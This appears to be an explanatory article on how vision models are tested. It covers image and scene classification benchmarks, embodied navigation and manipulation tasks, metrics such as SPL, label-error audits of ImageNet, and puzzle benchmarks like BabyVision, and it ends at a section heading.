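# Image classification and embodied tasks as tests of vision models

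## What vision benchmarks and embodied tasks are

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems to get useful information out of images and video. Most of these systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose numerical settings (their weights) come from training on many examples. Researchers use benchmarks to compare these systems. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues describe a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that a research community adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. The dataset supplies the problems, and the metric turns each model's answers into a number that researchers use to rank the models.

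The best-known vision benchmarks test image classification, in which a model assigns one label from a fixed list to a still image. People and animals also use sight for many other purposes, such as judging distance, steering, grasping and predicting where a thing will move next. Visual function means the whole range of these uses, including recognition. To account for this range, some researchers test vision models on embodied tasks, in which the model receives images, chooses actions in a real or simulated world, and receives new images that depend on those actions. Researchers disagree about how much weight each kind of test deserves.

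### How a classification benchmark works

For objects, the standard example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that grew out of it. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, so the list has 120 breeds of dog but no entry for "dog". From 2012 the contest had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The photographs came from Flickr and search engines, and paid online workers voted on whether each one showed the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

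A team entering the contest trains its model on the training images, which come with labels. It uses the validation images to compare versions of the model and adjust them. Then it runs the finished model on the test images and sends the answers to the organisers, who keep the test labels secret. If teams had those labels, they could tune their models to the test, and the scores would no longer measure how well the models perform on new photographs.

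For each image, the model scores all 1,000 labels and ranks them by score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring label is the official one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the official label is among the five highest-scoring. Papers often report the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. If a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple and its official label is "strawberry", a model that ranks "apple" first and "strawberry" second is wrong on top-1 but correct on top-5.

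The organisers allowed five guesses because of cases like this one. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each photograph has a single label, and the image doesn't show which object the label refers to. They also tried a third measure, which penalised mistaking one breed of dog for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the contest entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

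Scene classification follows the same procedure, but the labels are kinds of place. For *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) gathered over 10 million photographs of environments and built a benchmark from 365 categories, with about 1.8 million training images in total and 50 validation and 900 test images per category. One of the networks they trained reached 55.19% top-1 and 85.01% top-5 accuracy on the test images. Part of that gap comes from the labels. There is no clear line between a field and a forest, and a photograph of people camping in a junkyard was labeled "junkyard" while the network's top prediction was "campsite". Zhou and colleagues warned that top-1 accuracy may be ill-defined for many scenes, since several names can fit one place equally well.

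Both benchmarks are passive tests. The images are fixed before the model runs, and its answers don't affect the next image.

### The loop of an embodied task

An embodied task has a starting situation and a goal in place of a fixed set of images. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Embodied AI*, contrast "internet AI", which learns from images, video and text that people have collected online, with systems that learn by interacting with their surroundings from a first-person view. The literature uses the word agent for the model together with its real or simulated body. One trial goes like this:

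1. The agent's sensors deliver an observation, usually a camera image and sometimes also depth readings or the positions of the robot's joints.
2. The model chooses an action.
3. The action changes something: the camera has moved half a metre, or the cup has slid to the left. The sensors deliver a new observation.
4. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished, the goal condition comes true, or the trial runs out of steps.

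In an embodied task, two models that start in the same doorway may receive entirely different images ten steps later. A wrong turn does more harm than a single wrong answer because it affects every later view.

In an embodied task, the model need not receive a new image after every step. In *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated two-armed robots, the model produces 16 steps of movement at a time. On one set of tasks, the robot carries out 12 of them before the model receives a new image, and on the other set it carries out all 16.

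Most embodied tests of vision involve either navigation or manipulation. In navigation, the agent has to get somewhere. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, sort the goals into points, objects and areas. "Go to the spot 100 metres east and 300 metres north" is a point goal, "find a refrigerator" is an object goal, and "go to the kitchen" is an area goal. Task designers can also specify the goal with a photograph of the target or an instruction in ordinary language, such as "go past the sofa and stop at the second door". Finding a refrigerator requires knowing what refrigerators look like and which rooms people keep them in, whereas a point goal doesn't require this knowledge. The agent often has very few actions to choose from. One of the standard scenarios that Anderson and colleagues propose has five: move forward, move backward, rotate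 left, rotate right and terminate.

Some earlier researchers counted a trial as a success as soon as the agent came close to the goal, so an agent that passed the refrigerator without recognising it still scored. Anderson and colleagues recommended requiring the agent to signal that it has finished, and judging the result by its position at that moment. They also recommended measuring the remaining distance along a walkable route, since a spot on the far side of a wall is near in a straight line but may be a long way on foot. Finally, they asked researchers to report how much experience of a building the agent had before the test, because finding the kitchen in a familiar house is a different problem from finding it in a new one.

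In manipulation, the agent has to change the position or state of an object. *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) presents CortexBench, a benchmark of 17 tasks that covers both families as well as simple locomotion. In its tabletop tasks, a robot arm picks objects from a bin, presses a button, opens a drawer, uses a hammer and assembles parts. In others, a simulated hand turns a pen to a required orientation, or a wheeled robot drives up to a cluttered counter and picks up an object that was out of reach. The tasks of Liang and colleagues include passing an object from one arm to the other, using tools, and opening cabinets and microwaves. Manipulation tends to need finer control than a choice of five moves allows. For example, each step of movement for the humanoid robot in HIVE-Bench consists of 29 numbers.

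### Encoder and policy

In a system that acts, a visual encoder turns an image into numbers, and a policy turns those numbers, often along with an instruction, into actions. DINOv2, a widely used encoder, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and produces a list of 768 numbers for each patch. The policy receives these lists instead of the image.

A robot may fail to open a drawer because its encoder lost the position of the handle, or because its policy received the position but moved the arm badly. To compare encoders, researchers therefore hold the rest of the system constant. They freeze encoder A so that its weights don't change, train a policy on its output with a set number of demonstrations and training steps, and run the trials. They then repeat the process with encoder B. Each encoder needs its own trained policy, but the policies share the same design, training recipe and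 data. If the robot succeeds more often with encoder B, the difference should come from the encoder, apart from chance.

Majumdar and colleagues used frozen encoders for this reason, and they added an untrained encoder with random weights as a baseline. On the tabletop tasks it gave a success rate of 0.5%, compared with 91.2% for a trained encoder of the same size. On navigation towards a photographed goal, the rates were 42.1% and 64.7%. A policy can evidently learn to succeed fairly often on some tasks with very poor visual input, so the margin over such a baseline is more informative than the raw score.

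How the encoder is connected to the policy also affects the result. Liang and colleagues compared 20 encoders under one policy design, with 100,000 training updates for each policy. When they replaced the separate patches of each camera view with a single average and retrained the policy, the success rate on the kitchen tasks fell from 32.28% to 9.94% with the same DINOv2 encoder. A comparison of frozen encoders therefore always tests them under one particular connection to the policy. The alternative to freezing the encoder is fine-tuning it along with the policy, which often raises the success rate but makes it harder to tell how useful the encoder was beforehand.

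Researchers can also examine an encoder without a robot. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside a network without changing the network. For each label, a linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the label with the highest total. On ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong, while a probe on the last block of layers got 31% wrong. The later layers make information already in the pixels easier for a simple classifier to use, and a probe measures that ease of use.

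The linear probe has become the usual way to score an encoder on ImageNet when it never trained on ImageNet labels. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It freezes the encoder, trains one linear layer with 1,000 outputs on top of it for ten passes through the data, and reports top-1 accuracy on the validation images.

Probes can also show what a network's training has favoured. Zhou and colleagues trained the same network design twice, once on ImageNet and once on Places, and fitted linear classifiers to the features of each network. On a set of scene photographs, the Places network scored 56.12% and the ImageNet network 42.61%. The ImageNet network did better on a set of object photographs, scoring 87.73% to the Places network's 66.40%.

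### Success rate and SPL

The basic score for an embodied task is the success rate, the share of trials in which the agent meets the goal condition. In manipulation, the condition might be that the drawer is open. In navigation, the agent must stop within a set distance of the goal, and that distance varies widely. Anderson and colleagues recommend twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 metres for an agent 0.2 metres wide. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the usual limit for tasks in which the agent follows a spoken or written route. A 60% success rate under one rule is therefore not equivalent to 60% under the other.

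The same survey defines an oracle success rate, which counts a trial as a success if the agent came within the limit at any moment, even if it didn't stop there. If the oracle rate is far above the ordinary rate, the agent is reaching its goals but failing to stop at them.

Success rates also have sampling error. Liang and colleagues ran three rounds of 50 trials for each task. With 150 trials and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about four percentage points. Researchers usually average over many tasks, which reduces the error. Majumdar and colleagues recommend two summaries, the mean success rate over all benchmarks and the mean rank, which is the average of an encoder's ranks on the individual benchmarks.

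A plain success rate treats an agent that walks straight to the kitchen and one that first tours the whole house as equals. For navigation, Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trials. For trial i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. The "max" in the denominator keeps any trial from earning more than 1, which could otherwise happen when an agent stops just short of the goal but within the limit. Take three trials:

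| Trial | Shortest route | Route taken | Success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 12.5 m | Yes | 10 / 12.5 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 m | 15 m | No | 0 |
| 3 | 10 m | 10 m | Yes | 10 / 10 = 1 |

The SPL is (0.8 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.6, while the success rate is two in three, or about 0.67.

SPL combines success and path efficiency into one number, so different kinds of agent can share a score. An agent that succeeds in half its trials, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Anderson and colleagues considered 0.5 a good result in a reasonably complex building that the agent has not seen before. SPL also ignores time. As *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out, pausing or turning on the spot does not lower the score, and the shortest route, with its tight turns round obstacles, may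 well be slower than a longer, smoother one.

### Construct validity and rank correlation

Every score so far measures performance on a particular test, but people generally want to know something broader, such as how well a model sees. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is said to measure. For example, a high mark on the written theory test for new drivers is good evidence that somebody knows the road signs. Treating it as evidence that they can drive would require a further reason, such as records showing that people with high marks have fewer accidents. A road test can mislead too, because some good drivers will fail if the car has a faulty clutch.

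The term "construct validity" comes from psychological testing, and researchers now apply it to AI benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles introducing them offered evidence of construct validity. They recommend, among other things, that a test measure only the ability in question, which the test with the faulty clutch fails to do.

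According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a classification score by itself supports only an estimate of how often the model will be right on new images from the same source. Even this normally requires enough test images, drawn independently from one source and not used in building the model. Concluding from ImageNet scores that the field is getting better at image classification in general requires additional assumptions and a defense of them. Inferring visual function from classification requires still more assumptions. So does inferring the quality of a robot's vision from its success rate, since the robot's policy and body also contribute to its success.

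One way to test such assumptions is to check whether two measures rank the same models in the same order. Rank correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means reversed orders, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. Suppose one judge ranks five cakes A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four cakes differ by one place, and C is in the same place in both rankings. With no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in places for each cake and n is the number of cakes. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which means the judges largely agree.

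Liang and colleagues found a moderate correlation (ρ = 0.43) between their 20 encoders' success rates on the kitchen tasks and on the tabletop tasks. The encoder VC-1 had a higher success rate than V-JEPA 2.1 in the kitchen (28.44% vs. 18.67%) but a lower one on the tabletop (25.06% vs. 39.61%).

Rank correlation does not account for the size of the gaps between models. The best two encoders on the kitchen tasks were 0.61 points apart, while the tenth and eleventh on the tabletop tasks were 8.5 points apart, but each gap counts as one place. Studies also tend to compare few models, so the correlations are quite uncertain. Liang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.75 between success on the tabletop tasks and the error of a probe that reads the robot's intended movement from two camera frames (negative because a lower error went with more success). This is one of the strongest correlations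 they report, and its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to −0.40.

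## The case for classification as a test of vision

Supporters of classification first point out that recognising an object is hard. A coffee cup almost never produces the same image twice, because it may be further away, lying on its side, in shadow or half hidden behind a jug. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) define core object recognition as the ability to identify an object from a glance of less than 200 milliseconds, despite such changes and without any hint about which object to expect or where. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) had already put forward the idea in *Untangling invariant object recognition*.

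Classification is hard because the same object can cast many different patterns of light on the eye. A system has to label cars "car" whether they are near or far, seen from the front or from above, at dusk or in traffic, and never give that label to a plane. If each object always cast the same pattern, the system could store one pattern per object and look it up. DiCarlo and colleagues point out that machines are already better than people at that kind of matching.

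They explain the problem geometrically. The responses of a thousand neurons to one image can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. When the cup turns, the point moves, and all the views of the cup together form a curved surface. The views of the jug form another. In the responses of the eye's neurons, the two surfaces are crumpled together like sheets of paper in a ball, and no flat boundary can separate them. Later stages of the brain's recognition pathway flatten the surfaces and pull them apart, until a weighted sum of the responses is enough to tell cup from jug. When a linear probe sorts varied photographs correctly, the encoder has done much of this untangling.

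People and animals depend on recognizing what they see to find food, choose tools and deal with one another, and people also depend on it to read. Networks trained to classify images turned out to predict responses in the brain's recognition pathway, which gave neuroscientists a reason to follow classification scores.

Classification also has practical advantages. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, note that a common task gives researchers controlled conditions for comparing methods. They all use the same photographs and labels, and differences in robot hardware can't affect the results. The test needs no robot or simulator, and anyone can rerun it years later. In 2012 AlexNet, a large convolutional network trained on graphics processors, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Convolutional networks apply the same small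 filters across the whole image. Other teams could compare AlexNet directly with their own methods, and convolutional networks soon spread through the rest of computer vision. Fang and colleagues consider this a clear case of progress on ImageNet carrying over to other tasks.

### Transfer to other image datasets

AlexNet is only one example, but Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) looked for a general relation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on other datasets in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They took 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet top-1 accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% and tested each on 12 other image datasets, whose subjects included foods, birds, cars, aircraft, textures, flowers and 397 kinds of scene. They tested each network both by fitting a linear probe to the frozen network and by fine-tuning the whole network on the new dataset. They converted the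 accuracies to log odds, so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than a step from 50% to 51%, and then averaged each network's results.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and this average was 0.99 for the frozen networks and 0.96 for the fine-tuned ones, both close to the maximum of 1. This is the ordinary correlation r, which has the same scale as ρ but measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

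However, Kornblith and colleagues got the correlation of 0.99 only after retraining all 16 networks with the same settings. With the versions that other teams had published, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. The cause was a handful of training settings, such as label smoothing, which teaches a network to be slightly less certain of the official label. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their effect on transfer was about as large as the difference between the worst and the best of the 16 networks. This matters in practice because anyone who downloads an encoder gets the published version.

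Kornblith later returned to the question with Fang and Schmidt, who noticed that all 12 datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google, much as ImageNet did. Fang and colleagues therefore tested 19 networks on six datasets that specialists had collected for their own purposes. They tuned each network's training extensively for each dataset. The table gives their results for the networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

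| Dataset | Points gained per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins under the microscope | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera traps | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Diseased cassava leaves | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Eye disease in retinal photographs | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

Fang and colleagues checked whether the line for the retinal photographs was flat only because the dataset was easy and every decent network had reached the ceiling. The photographs came from a public competition, whose winning entry scored 0.936 on a measure where 1 is perfect. With larger images, more varied training pictures and extra data, an older network, ResNet-50, reached 0.896, and ResNet-152, which is deeper and more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890. There was room to improve, but using a better ImageNet network did not raise the score.

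In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) found a similar pattern with newer encoders. He fitted linear probes to 46 frozen encoders on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton and telling individual beluga whales apart. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the ecology score was 0.55 across all encoders and 0.42 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.65) among those above 75% on ImageNet. For example, DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet but average 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecology tasks. BioCLIP 2, an encoder made for biology, matches DINOv2's ecology average with only 80.0% on ImageNet.

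The drop from 0.55 to 0.42 is weak evidence by itself, because correlations tend to fall when the models compared have similar scores. But this can't fully explain the drop. Kornblith and colleagues found their near-perfect correlation among networks only nine points apart, and narrowing the range does not normally flatten a slope. A better explanation is that ImageNet accuracy is a good guide to how an encoder will do on photographs like the ones people post online, but a poor guide to choosing between strong encoders for other kinds of image. Robot control differs even more from classifying those photographs, so it needs separate evidence.

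### Tests that a model can pass without recognising much

The transfer studies treat each dataset's score as a fair measure of recognition, which is safe only if a much simpler ability couldn't produce the same score. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, examined Caltech101, a standard test from before ImageNet with 9,144 photographs in 102 categories. They built a model that should have failed, because it had no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, size or pose. It had 96 filters, each of which responded to stripes of one width and orientation, roughly as cells do in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. A linear classifier then sorted the photographs using the filters' output.

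The model classified 61% of the photographs correctly after 15 training examples per category and 67% after 30, where guessing would give less than 1%. Its accuracy matched or exceeded that of five leading systems of the time.

Pinto and colleagues doubted Caltech101 as a test, so they made a second one from three-dimensional computer models of cars and planes, which let them control how much the position, size and pose varied. Although the new test looked far easier, with two categories instead of 102, the vision model's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as the variation increased. Training on 15 times as many images barely helped. The model could do well on Caltech101 without handling the variation that makes recognition hard, because the photographers had framed their subjects and the backgrounds differed from category to category.

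Pinto and colleagues still wanted recognition tests, but ones that controlled the variation in the images. They recommended running a deliberately simple model on every new benchmark to see how much of the score simple methods can achieve.

ImageNet is much larger and more varied than Caltech101, but the people who took its photographs also chose what to photograph and how. In 2019 Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published *ObjectNet*, a test set that randomized those choices. They paid online workers to photograph objects at home. For each photograph, the worker's phone showed which of four rooms to use, which of 50 orientations to give the object (illustrated by an animated box), and which of three camera angles to use. A worker might have to lay a chair on its side in the bathroom and photograph it from above. Barbu and colleagues checked every picture and kept 50,000 of 95,824. The objects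 are mostly centred and rarely hidden, which makes the test easier than ImageNet in those respects.

ObjectNet has 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. In a preliminary test, seven annotators correctly identified the objects in ObjectNet pictures about 95% of the time. Between the best and worst conditions, the networks' accuracy differed by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for object orientations and 15 for camera angles. When Barbu and colleagues counted only the favourable conditions, most of the drop disappeared. Retraining on ObjectNet pictures helped less than retraining usually does. ResNet-152 went from 29% to 39% after its last layer was retrained on eight pictures per category, and to only 50% after 64.

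Part of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet came from having to find the object in the picture. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that cropping each picture to the object raised accuracy by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Accuracy was still lower than on ImageNet.

These results cast more doubt on using ImageNet to predict accuracy elsewhere than on using it to rank networks. The networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but a score of 80% on ImageNet did not mean that a network would be right about 80% of the time in someone's house. The size of the gap was measured on networks that learned from ImageNet alone and are now at least eight years old, so current encoders may not lose as much.

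### Label errors and where ImageNet stands now

Later audits found far more wrong labels than the contest organisers had found. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains how errors could get through. The workers who checked the photographs were asked whether each one contained a given category, and they never saw the other 999 options. A worker asked whether a small terrier is a Norfolk terrier may well say yes without knowing that "Norwich terrier" is also on the list.

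Tsipras and colleagues asked workers the same question about several candidate labels for each of 10,000 validation images. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Some pairs of categories, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", overlap so much that no network in the study could tell them apart much better than chance.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared people with networks in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, counting an answer as correct if it named anything in the image. They collected the answers of 72 networks on about 40,000 images and reviewed every distinct answer by hand. Five of the researchers then trained for the task and labelled 2,000 images themselves, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers closely followed ImageNet's original procedure.

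On the ImageNet half, the best person scored 97.3% and the best network 95.5%. On the ImageNetV2 half, the network's score fell to 89.6%, while each person's score changed by no more than a point. People did worst on animals. All five misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the five people scored between 97.0% and 99.1% on ImageNet, while the network scored 95.0%, and the network trailed by more on ImageNetV2.

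This comparison is fairer than most, but it does not test core object recognition, because the people took a median of 26 seconds per image and could consult 100 example photographs of each category and a guide they had written. Three of them had also reviewed the test images more than six months earlier, although the best scorer had not. Classifiers have improved since 2020, so the results are more useful for showing where people and networks differ than for judging which perform better today.

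In the newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation images with suggestions from vision models and drew a box around each object that stood out. About 12% of the official labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 categories. These figures depend on who does the checking. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this audit with an earlier one and found that for 86% of images the two audits agree on whether the label is right.

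Volkov and colleagues also scored current models on the old and new labels. Under the new labels, a prediction is correct if it matches any object the annotators marked, so the scoring is more lenient. The last column covers images with only one label, where the old and new labels agree.

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Undisputed single-label images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
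| SigLIP2-g, an encoder trained on images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4, a vision-language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

Oddly, correcting thousands of labels hardly changed EVA-02's score. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why, with figures for 625 of the categories. By those figures, where the annotators replaced the official label with others, EVA-02 still gave the rejected label about 60% of the time, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o, an older vision-language model. EVA-02 learned from training labels produced by the same process as the test labels, so some of its lead comes from reproducing ImageNet's mistakes.

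Vision-language models answer in words, so their scores also depend on how those words are matched to ImageNet's list of class names. Kisel and colleagues tested one model, LLaVA-OneVision, in two ways on the same images. It scored 43.4% when it had to reproduce a name from the list, and 62.0% when it could answer freely and a program found the nearest name.

Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels over the validation images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61% had a wrong label, and 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11%, or about 200 of the 50,000 images, showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers could name. Individual classifiers still make other mistakes, as EVA-02's 96.9% shows, but very little in ImageNet is too hard for all of them.

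Guo shows that building a harder test from images that models get wrong can collect bad labels, because a model also "fails" an image when the label is wrong. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A also started from a model's failures, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects, and Guo estimates its label error rate at 10%, no worse than ImageNet's own. A harder recognition test is therefore possible, but it takes careful human checking.

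### What a label leaves out

The complaint discussed so far is that classification benchmarks measure recognition badly. Much of it is justified, and researchers can answer it with better datasets by correcting the labels, randomising the viewpoints and adding images from microscopes and camera traps.

Critics also complain that recognition is only part of vision, and better photographs won't fix that. An encoder that scored 100% on a perfect version of ObjectNet would recognise a mug at any angle in any room. We still wouldn't know whether it could tell how far away the mug was, or whether a hand could reach it without knocking over a jug. DiCarlo and colleagues themselves list tracking, avoiding obstacles and grasping among the other things vision does, and leave them outside their subject. They chose core recognition because it is clearly defined and practical to study. That justifies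 studying it first, but not treating a recognition score as a score for vision as a whole.

Scene labels make the limits of classification easier to see. A robot looking for a refrigerator can use the label "kitchen" to choose that room over a bathroom, and can expect to find a sink and a worktop there. But the label carries no information about the layout, such as where the worktop is or whether a chair is blocking the way to it. It also leaves out the room's affordances, which are the actions a place allows a particular body to take. An adult can reach a worktop that a small wheeled robot can't, but the room's label is the same for both.

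Correcting doubtful scene names would make them more reliable but would add no information about layout or use. One such name is "lakeshore" in Shankar and colleagues' images, for a scene that could equally well be a seashore. Adding more names helps only a little. For an ImageNet photograph labelled "barbershop", Volkov and colleagues' annotators added labels for a television, a typewriter keyboard, a vase, a wall clock and a digital clock. They also drew a box around each object and noted that the television is a reflection in the mirror. A classification score ignores the boxes and the note, so it treats the reflection the same as a television that someone could walk up to and switch on.

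A model can also recognise the things in an image but miss which of them matter. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) distinguishes between misnaming an object in a description of an image and recognising a relevant object but leaving it out. One older model recognised the people in a picture but did not mention them. Recent vision-language models rarely make the second mistake on the images tested, but a test with one label per image could not have revealed this improvement.

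Naming an object and acting on it require different information. To name a mug correctly, a system has to give the same answer wherever the mug is and whichever way its handle points, but a robot needs to know the mug's position and the handle's direction to pick it up. An encoder can keep both kinds of information, and many do to some degree, because identifying an object doesn't require discarding its position. An encoder that discarded the handle's position would score just as well on a naming test, but a robot using it would probably perform worse, as one did when Liang and colleagues averaged DINOv2's patches together.

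## The case for harder questions about images and video

Some researchers agree that naming objects is too narrow a test of vision, but they would widen it without robots or simulators. They ask harder questions about a fixed image, such as how many blocks are in a pile, where a tangled line ends, or whether a car would fit between two others. The model still doesn't have to act in an environment, so these tests are as easy to repeat as classification.

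A fixed image also makes it easier to test one ability at a time. A model that fails to fill in a form on a computer screen may have misread the screen, planned badly or written faulty code. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., 2026) makes this point about benchmarks for computer use and computer-aided design, whose tasks combine perception with coding and reasoning. If the whole task is to follow one rope through a tangle, which people do easily, a failure is much stronger evidence of a problem with perception.

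These tests pose questions that must be answered in words, so they rank vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. A wrong answer can come from the visual encoder or from the language model that receives its output, so even a simple question about a picture does not isolate the encoder the way a linear probe does.

### From simple shapes to filmed rooms

An early example is CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions about how they relate. To answer "What colour is the cylinder behind the small sphere?", a model has to find the sphere, work out what is behind it, pick out the cylinder and report its colour, which takes more than knowing the names of the shapes. Because a program generates the scenes and the questions, the designers know every correct answer.

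VSI-Bench applies the same idea to videos of real rooms, filmed by someone walking through a home. The model answers questions about how many chairs there are, how far apart two pieces of furniture are, or which way to turn to get from one to the other. Often no single frame shows everything the question mentions, so the model has to combine views, but it cannot control where the camera goes.

### BabyVision

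Babies can tell shapes apart and follow moving objects before they learn to talk. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that do well on university-level questions can do such things too.

They took 22 types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, and picked four or five sample pictures of each type. They searched the web for similar pictures, leaving out any that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge, and collected about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a full solution for each usable picture. Two experts independently checked every question and kept it only if they agreed on the answer and the reasoning. This left 388 questions, each with its own picture. About a third are multiple choice, and the others require the model to fill in an answer.

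Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. For each of the four puzzle families, the table shows one type that was harder for Gemini and one that was easier, with the adults' score in brackets.

| Family | Types | Harder for Gemini | Easier for Gemini |
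|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 8 | Finding identical figures: 14.7 (80.0) | Counting clusters: 66.7 (88.9) |
| Visual tracking | 5 | Following lines to their ends: 13.2 (89.5) | Finding a route on a metro map: 58.3 (91.7) |
| Spatial perception | 5 | Counting stacked blocks: 20.5 (100) | Choosing the view from another side: 66.7 (93.8) |
| Visual pattern recognition | 4 | Mirrored patterns: 40.0 (88.9) | Logical patterns: 67.9 (100) |

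There are only about 18 questions per type on average, so the scores for single types are rough.

One of the tracking puzzles shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core, each at the start of a line. The lines wind across one another and end at a blue, a yellow and a green bin. The solver has to work out which bin each piece of rubbish goes into. A person can trace the cup's line with a finger, keeping the same direction at each crossing. The cup goes into the blue bin, the newspaper into the yellow and the apple core into the green.

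Gemini described a route from the cup that went left, down the outermost path, along the bottom and up to the green bin, but it had switched to a different line at a crossing. It matched the apple core to the blue bin and assigned the newspaper to the remaining bin by elimination. The newspaper's bin was correct, but the answer as a whole was wrong. With one item per bin, there are six possible answers, so a random guess would be correct one time in six.

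Counting stacked blocks is hard for a different reason: some of the blocks are hidden. A block on the second layer normally has one underneath it, and the person counting has to include it even if they can't see it. The adults got all of these puzzles right.

Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version of the test to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each age group. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with adults is more reliable, because the children came from a single school population and each question they answered was worth five points.

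*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a separate set of puzzles, ten tasks of 50 questions each. GPT-5 had the highest average of the 20 models, 67.3, compared with 95.3 for children aged six and seven, although only three children took the test. GPT-5's lowest score was again for visual tracking, at 48.0. Since two independent benchmarks found this trouble with following lines, it is less likely to come from one badly made set of pictures.

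KidVis is less successful at separating abilities. Wang and colleagues report scores for six of them, but every task counts towards two abilities. "Tracking" and "concentration" each depend on three tasks, and both include tracing a path and finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid. A model that is bad at tracing paths will therefore also look bad at concentrating.

### Why models fail at such puzzles

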